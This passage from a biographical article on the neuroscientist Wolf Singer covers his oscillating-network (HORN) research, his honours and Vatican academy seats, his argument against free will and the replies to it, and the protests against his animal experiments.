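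Singer believes that brains exploit these dynamics in ways that most artificial neural networks do not. In a feed-forward network, signals pass through the layers in one direction, and units in later layers come to represent particular combinations of features, such as red and vertical. Brains do this too, but Singer argues that they can't rely on it alone, because the possible combinations far outnumber the available cells. They also use recurrent connections to form temporary groups, so the same cells can be combined in new ways. Connections in the brain change according to the timing of activity in the cells they join. Engineers usually train artificial networks with backpropagation, which traces errors back to the connections responsible and adjusts them, and Singer considers this biologically implausible. He also notes that brain cells all interact at once, while a digital computer has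 to simulate their interactions in steps. Given these differences, he thinks it premature to discuss whether machines could be conscious or morally responsible. He made this comparison when programs that recognised images or played Go were the leading examples of artificial intelligence. Today's language models use a mechanism called attention, which works out how the words in each text relate to one another, so they don't need a separate unit for every combination. This weakens his argument about the number of combinations, but not his points about timing and learning.

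### A simulated network that oscillates

Singer noted in his 2021 review, *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, that rhythms have an undisputed function in the control of movement. Their role in perception is harder to test because an experimenter can hardly switch them off in a living brain without changing anything else.

In a simulation that is easy. Effenberger, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *The functional role of oscillatory dynamics in neocortical circuits*, built artificial networks whose rhythm they could turn on and off. Felix Effenberger was the first author and Singer the last. They call the design a harmonic oscillator recurrent network, or HORN. Each unit represents a small circuit of excitatory and inhibitory cells and behaves like a weight on a spring, which swings when something pushes it and gradually comes to rest. Its displacement *x* obeys the equation

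ẍ + 2γẋ + ω²x = F

Here ẋ is the unit's velocity, ẍ is its acceleration, ω is its natural frequency, γ is the damping, and F is the input from the stimulus and from other units. If γ is smaller than ω, a unit given a single push oscillates at a frequency of √(ω² − γ²), and its amplitude decays as e^(−γt). If γ is larger than ω, the unit returns to rest without oscillating. The researchers could therefore remove the oscillations by changing one number, without changing the rest of the network.

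In the main test, the network had to identify handwritten digits from a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images. It received each image row by row as a stream of 784 brightness values, so a vertical stroke became a bright pixel every 28 steps. A unit that naturally oscillates once every 28 steps receives each of these pulses at the same point in its cycle, so its oscillations grow through resonance, just as well-timed pushes send a playground swing higher. The networks worked best when their natural frequency was close to one cycle in 28 steps, so they were apparently using resonance to detect strokes.

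The researchers compared HORNs with networks that have no built-in rhythm. The simplest had "leaky" units, which add up their inputs and slowly lose the total. The other two types, LSTM and GRU, have trained gates that control what they keep and discard. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the networks about the same number of adjustable values. With roughly 2,500 of them, a HORN had 43 units, a GRU network 25 and an LSTM network 22. The team trained ten networks of each type from random starting points, using a form of backpropagation adapted to recurrent networks. Singer had earlier written that backpropagation could not train such networks.

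The HORNs learned faster, coped much better with noise, and did more with few adjustable values. Their advantage was greatest in small networks. Performance fell when the damping was high enough to stop the oscillation, which is the most direct evidence that the rhythm helped. But a well-tuned network of leaky units sometimes did well too. Effenberger and colleagues attribute this partly to the way the simulation advances in time steps, which makes both kinds of network easier to train.

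The result also complicates Singer's original idea. Before training, the units of a HORN with identical settings largely oscillated together. As the network learned, overall synchrony decreased and more complicated patterns of partial synchrony appeared, different for each digit. A network in which everything is synchronised can't distinguish much. It mattered which units synchronised and when, and this is closer to binding by synchrony than a general increase in rhythm would have been.

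The team then added features of real brains. Giving the units different natural frequencies helped with the harder tasks, as did varying the signal delays between them. Many two-layer networks also outperformed a single layer of comparable size, especially when the upper layer oscillated more slowly. Performance dropped when both layers had the same preferred frequency. None of these changes required more adjustable values, so the variability of the cortex may be useful.

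The simulations show that oscillations can help a network compute, but not that the cortex uses them this way. The digit test also suits an oscillator unusually well, because reading an image row by row creates a regular beat that the eye never receives. The researchers partly addressed this by scrambling the order of the pixels, which removes the beat, and by testing the networks on spoken digits and on predicting a mathematical time series. The HORNs kept an advantage, particularly when they were small. The model also doesn't reproduce the frequency changes seen in real cortex, so it can't resolve the objection based on image contrast. The Ernst Strüngmann Institute's press release, *Researchers discover novel computational principle based on oscillatory brain dynamics* (2025), overstated the findings by calling the work "compelling evidence" that the brain's rhythms play a crucial role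 in processing information.

The network could be useful in engineering even if the brain doesn't work this way. Effenberger and Singer have applied for a European patent on hardware versions of it. An electronic circuit can oscillate by itself, while a digital computer has to calculate each small step of the motion. *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network* (2025) describes a network of four oscillating units that classifies handwritten digits. The researchers trained a digital copy, then transferred its settings to the circuit. In a report summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Ernst-Strüngmann-Institut der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft*, Effenberger and Singer call the hardware robust and highly energy-efficient, but four units are too few to show that a network large enough to be useful would save as much energy.

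Other researchers have begun to build on the idea. *Frequency-Based Reservoir computing* (2026) cites the HORN results in support of computing with oscillations, but uses a different model of brain rhythms. Its network needed noise to make accurate predictions, whereas a HORN only has to withstand it. Singer, now 83, has continued the work with Effenberger. In 2026 they and their colleagues presented two posters, one on using oscillators to recognise speech and one on imitating brain rhythms, including the sleep spindles Singer had recorded for his thesis.

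## Which honours and academy seats has he received, and why was his Vatican seat challenged?

Singer has won prizes both for his research and for explaining brain science to the public. Several academies have elected him, and since 1992 he has been a member of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Vatican's scientific academy. By his account, conservative members of parliament asked the Vatican how he could be a member. They were probably objecting to his public argument that people have no free will, which made him famous in Germany well beyond his field.

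### Prizes and state honours

In 1991 Singer won the IPSEN Foundation's prize for research on neuronal plasticity, together with Torsten Wiesel and Ursula Bellugi. Wiesel had helped introduce the eye-covering experiment that Singer's group used in kittens, and Bellugi studied sign language and the brain. Singer received the Ernst Jung Prize, a German award for medical research, in 1994. In 2000 he shared the Körber Prize with four other scientists for a project on the perception of shape, which aimed to apply insights from nature to technology. One of the four was Christoph von der Malsburg, who developed much of the theory of binding by synchrony. In 2013 the Leopoldina awarded Singer its Cothenius Medal, which honours a scientist's life's work.

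The Leopoldina also lists two smaller awards named after scientists whose work relates to his early research. The Hans Berger Prize (2003) is named after the psychiatrist who first recorded a human EEG, and the Hebb Award (2006) after the psychologist who proposed the Hebbian rule.

He received the Max Planck Prize for Public Science in 2001 and the German Research Foundation's Communicator Prize in 2003 for his public communication, before the argument over free will peaked. France made him a knight of the Legion of Honour in 2002. Germany awarded him the Order of Merit, First Class, in 2011, the year he retired as director.

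Singer was president of the European Neuroscience Association, which individual scientists joined directly. The Federation of European Neuroscience Societies, whose members are national and specialist societies, replaced it in 1998.

### The academies

Singer joined the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities in 1992, the Leopoldina in 1998 and the Russian Academy of Sciences, as a foreign member, in 2007. The US National Academy of Sciences elected him in 2017 as one of 21 new foreign associates, now called international members. The Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's *Wolf Singer elected to National Academy of Sciences* quotes the citation, which praises "distinguished and continuing achievements in original research". All 21 received the same citation, so it doesn't refer to any particular discovery of his.

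The pope appoints the 80 members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences for life from candidates the academy proposes. The academy traces its history to a society founded in Rome in 1603, to which Galileo belonged, and it took its present name and statutes in 1936. Its mission is to honour pure science, protect its freedom and encourage research, according to the Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics' *Reinhard Genzel appointed to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2020). Members need not be Catholic or even religious; the physicist Stephen Hawking, an atheist, belonged for more than thirty years.

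Some CVs confuse the academy with the Pontifical Council for Culture, a former Vatican department that promoted dialogue between the Church and modern culture. The Leopoldina's list omits the academy and shows two five-year terms for Singer as a consultor, or adviser, to the council, starting in 1992 and 2011. The 1992 entry is most likely a mistake for his appointment to the academy, but Pope Benedict XVI did appoint him to the council in 2011.

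### The case against free will

Singer gave a lecture on free will in Essen in 2003 and made his argument in a national newspaper, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, in January 2004. One line from that piece became notorious: "Circuits determine us: we should stop talking about freedom." That year the journalist Christian Geyer, who distrusted the neuroscientists' claims, published a book of 30 contributions to the dispute, most of which had appeared in the same newspaper since late 2003. In *What Naturalists Always Knew about Freedom*, Löffler called the dispute "perhaps the central debate in German-speaking popular science" of those years. He counted Singer among the main participants, along with the psychologist Wolfgang Prinz and the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth.

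The fullest version of the argument is in an essay by Singer, in *Entscheidungsgrundlagen* ("The bases of decisions"), and lecture slides by Singer cover its first steps. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The behaviour of simple animals follows entirely from processes in their nervous systems, and the known laws of nature are enough to describe these.
2. The human brain works on the same principles. From snails to the human cortex, nerve cells have kept the same molecular components and ways of signalling, and evolution has mainly added more cells and more complex connections. Human thought and decisions must therefore also consist of processes that obey natural laws.
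3. A decision is a competition between patterns of activity in dozens of brain areas, with no referee. The brain's wiring and its state a moment earlier settle which pattern wins. If several outcomes are equally likely, random fluctuations can tip the balance.
4. Conscious deliberation takes place in the same cortex as unconscious decisions and follows the same principles, so it is no freer.
5. A person who does something wrong could not have acted differently at that moment. To condemn such people as evil is to condemn them for the way their brains happened to develop.

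Upbringing and culture are also part of this chain of causes. Singer argues that they shape the connections between nerve cells, much as the striped drum had shaped his kittens' visual cortex. A request or a command activates particular brain regions, just as a flash of light does. Arguments can therefore change what a person decides, but only as one of the causes.

If the third step allows for chance, the brain is not strictly deterministic. But this doesn't rescue free will, since a person has no more control over a random fluctuation than over a fixed cause.

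Singer attributes the feeling of freedom to the limits of self-knowledge. People can name only the motives they are aware of, and they take these for the whole explanation, although other motives may have decided what they did. He points out that people can be given instructions without becoming aware of them. They carry out the action and then usually give a sensible reason of their own, which they sincerely believe. Such cases prove that people can be wrong about why they acted, but not that they usually are. Singer concedes that nobody knows what share of the reasons people give for everyday decisions is invented.

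### Guilt and punishment

To apply this to the courts, Singer imagines an offender who seems fully conscious of what he is doing. Doctors then find, by chance, a tumour in the part of his frontal lobe that he needs to recall social rules when making decisions. Most people would now be lenient. But the same defect can have causes that don't show up on any scan, such as genes that make social rules hard to store, or an upbringing in which he was never taught them firmly enough. Singer concludes, "Keiner kann anders als er ist", roughly "No one can act other than as he is."

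The tumour example doesn't fully support Singer's conclusion. The tumour excuses the man because it damaged an ability, and Singer's hidden causes are mostly damaged abilities too. They give courts a reason to look harder for impairments, but they don't show that an offender with intact abilities deserves the same leniency, unless one already accepts that any cause excuses. German criminal law makes this distinction by excusing people whose serious mental disorder prevents them from understanding that an act is wrong or from acting on that understanding. A judge can apply this rule without deciding whether the universe is deterministic.

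This may be why lawyers were hard to persuade. Singer told Gehirn & Geist, a popular German magazine on psychology and brain research, that the penal system in particular needed rethinking, and that he was astonished by how little his field's findings had affected legal circles. He had discussed free will with judges of the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe.

His practical proposals were milder than the famous line suggests. In his essay he insists that society must keep judging behaviour and using education, rewards and sanctions to make unwanted decisions less likely. Offenders should get the chance to learn better, and if everything else fails, society may protect itself by locking them up. Only the justification would change. Courts would hold the whole person accountable, including the unconscious part, instead of grading people by how free they had been. The headline of Laura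 Spinney's August 2004 *Guardian* article on the subject, "I'm not guilty – but my brain is", fits Singer's view badly because he rejects the idea of a person separate from the brain.

Singer hopes this view would make people more humane towards offenders, but it could also have the opposite effect. In German law, guilt both justifies punishment and limits it, because a sentence may not exceed what the offender's guilt deserves. If the only purpose of detention is to protect the public, a petty thief who keeps stealing could stay locked up longer than a murderer who is no longer dangerous. Singer's account would need another principle to prevent this, and in his essay he leaves the courts to work with pragmatic rules as before.

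### Bieri's reply and other objections

The best-known philosophical reply came from Peter Bieri, a professor in Berlin who also wrote novels as Pascal Mercier. fluter's *Mein Wille geschehe*, a June 2005 article for young readers, contrasted his view with that of the neurobiologists. Bieri accepted that science may describe people as deterministic systems but denied that this makes them unfree. A teaching text from the Schliemann-Gymnasium (2020) quotes his definition of a free will as one that follows the person's judgement about what it is right to want. By this definition, a smoker who decides to stop has a free will if they then stop, but not if they light another cigarette.

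On this definition, people are free if they can say that they would have acted differently had they judged differently, even if they could not have decided differently in exactly the same circumstances. Every step of this can have a cause in the brain. Compatibilism is the view that freedom and determinism can both be true.

Bieri also accused the neuroscientists of a category mistake, applying a concept to the wrong kind of thing. He compared a person to a painting. A chemist can describe every pigment on the canvas without mentioning what the picture shows, but that doesn't mean the picture shows nothing. Similarly, a description of nerve cells contains no reasons or decisions because these belong to another description of the same person. According to Scheffer, in *Praktische Freiheit*, Bieri relied here on the fact that people cannot do without the idea of themselves as agents who act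 for reasons.

Singer and Bieri could agree on every fact about the brain and still disagree about freedom, because they mean different things by the word. Bieri's meaning is closer to how people and courts use it, since they ask whether someone understood and controlled an action, not whether it had a cause. Singer's point about invented reasons is a bigger problem for Bieri than determinism is. If hidden motives often determine what people do, and people make up their reasons afterwards, then judgement controls the will less often than people think, which would make freedom in Bieri's sense rarer but not an illusion.

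The philosopher Ansgar Beckermann, in *Alles Illusion*, classed Singer and Roth as hard determinists, who believe that determinism is true and rules out freedom. He found this position very unattractive and cited a 1962 essay by the British philosopher Peter Strawson. Strawson argued that attitudes such as resentment and gratitude are so much a part of human relationships that people could hardly give them up because of a theory.

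Singer also met opposition from biologists. Martin Heisenberg, a neurobiologist who studied the behaviour of flies, objected in *Freier Wille und Naturwissenschaft* that eminent specialists might have trouble fitting free will into their picture of the world, but that this was not a finding of science. He thought science had instead removed obstacles to understanding free will. *Warum Zweifel am omnipotenten Erklärungsansatz der Hirnforscher begründet sind* (2005), published in Forschung Frankfurt, the magazine of Singer's own university, compared him and Roth to therapists treating patients whom everyday language had confused. The dispute has continued since his directorship ended, and the philosopher Brigitte Falkenburg prepared a second edition of her book-length critique in 2023.

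### The "Manifest" of 2004

Singer was also one of eleven neuroscientists who published a joint statement in *Gehirn & Geist* later in 2004. *Das Manifest* (Monyer, Rösler and colleagues, 2004) was more cautious than his newspaper article. It divided brain research into three levels and reported great progress on the highest (whole brain areas) and the lowest (single cells and molecules). The eleven wrote that they knew "frighteningly little" about the middle level, where hundreds or thousands of cells work together. Brain scans were of limited help because they measure energy use, and the eleven compared using them to working out how a computer functions from its power consumption.

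They thought it unrealistic to expect an answer on free will within ten years. They predicted that within 20 to 30 years people would regard mind, feelings, acts of will and freedom of action as natural processes, and that considerable upheavals in humanity's image of itself would follow. This does not go as far as Singer's own conclusion, because freedom of action can be a natural process and still exist. Bieri could have accepted their wording.

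Frank Rösler, one of the eleven, explained in an accompanying essay why even a deterministic brain would remain unpredictable. He assumed 10¹² nerve cells, each connected to at least 10,000 others, or about 10¹⁶ connections in all. If a tenth of the brain takes part in a change of state, an observer would have to know the activity of 10¹¹ cells and the exact strength of 10¹⁵ connections. At ten changes a second, the brain goes through 600 a minute, altering its own connections as it does so. Later counts put the total nearer to 10¹¹ cells, but the task is hardly feasible even with a tenth as many. So nobody could use Singer's determinism to calculate whether a particular person will commit a murder.

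The eleven expected to be able to make rough predictions of mental disorders and tendencies in behaviour and to take "countermeasures", and they acknowledged that this raised many ethical questions. A legal system based on preventing harm rather than on guilt would be under particular pressure to use such predictions.

Prinz, who also considered free will an illusion, published a dissent beside the statement. He doubted that brain research alone could explain consciousness, because people are products of their culture as well as their biology. He also found the eleven inconsistent, because they had promised that understanding a Bach fugue does not lessen its beauty, yet expected understanding the brain to overturn people's image of themselves. Prinz replied that one has to be a reductionist entirely or not at all.

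Another of the eleven, Luhmann (2021), reviewed the accuracy of the forecasts in a lecture, *Das Manifest der Hirnforschung*. The technical forecasts were fairly accurate, since researchers can now record from very large numbers of cells in awake animals. The medical ones were much less accurate. The statement predicted that within about ten years scientists would understand the main causes of Alzheimer's disease and probably treat it far better, but the first drugs to slow it came years later and have only modest effects.

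### The complaint to the Vatican

The story of the complaint depends on Singer's word. If it happened as he describes, the politicians had an understandable question but weak grounds for removing him. The Catholic Church teaches that people have free will and are responsible for their sins, and he had publicly denied that people have free will. But the academy's rules did not require him to share the Church's beliefs.

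He kept his seat. His appointment to the Council for Culture in 2011, seven years after the newspaper debate, also suggests that his views did not trouble the Vatican much. At the time he was even on the advisory board of the Giordano Bruno Foundation, a German organisation that promotes secular humanism and criticises religion. He left that board in 2012.

### Protests against his animal experiments

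Animal-rights campaigners also protested against Singer's experiments on cats and monkeys. He argued that scientists should explain and defend such research in public. The subject was politically important in the years when he won his communication prizes, because in 2002 the German parliament made animal protection a constitutional goal, alongside the existing guarantee of free research.

The scientific case for the experiments follows from the gap that Singer and his co-signatories described in 2004. Brain scans can't show how groups of cells work together, so researchers have to record from the cells directly, which is rarely possible in people. Monyer and colleagues expected most of this work to use animals. Because an anaesthetised brain does not solve problems, the animals would have to be awake, free of pain and behaving naturally.

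This is a better reply to the charge that the experiments are useless than to the charge that they are cruel. Brain tissue has no pain receptors, but implanting electrodes requires surgery, and laboratories commonly restrict how much monkeys drink so that the animals will work for sips of juice. Neuroscientists have no special authority to settle the moral question of whether the knowledge justifies this.
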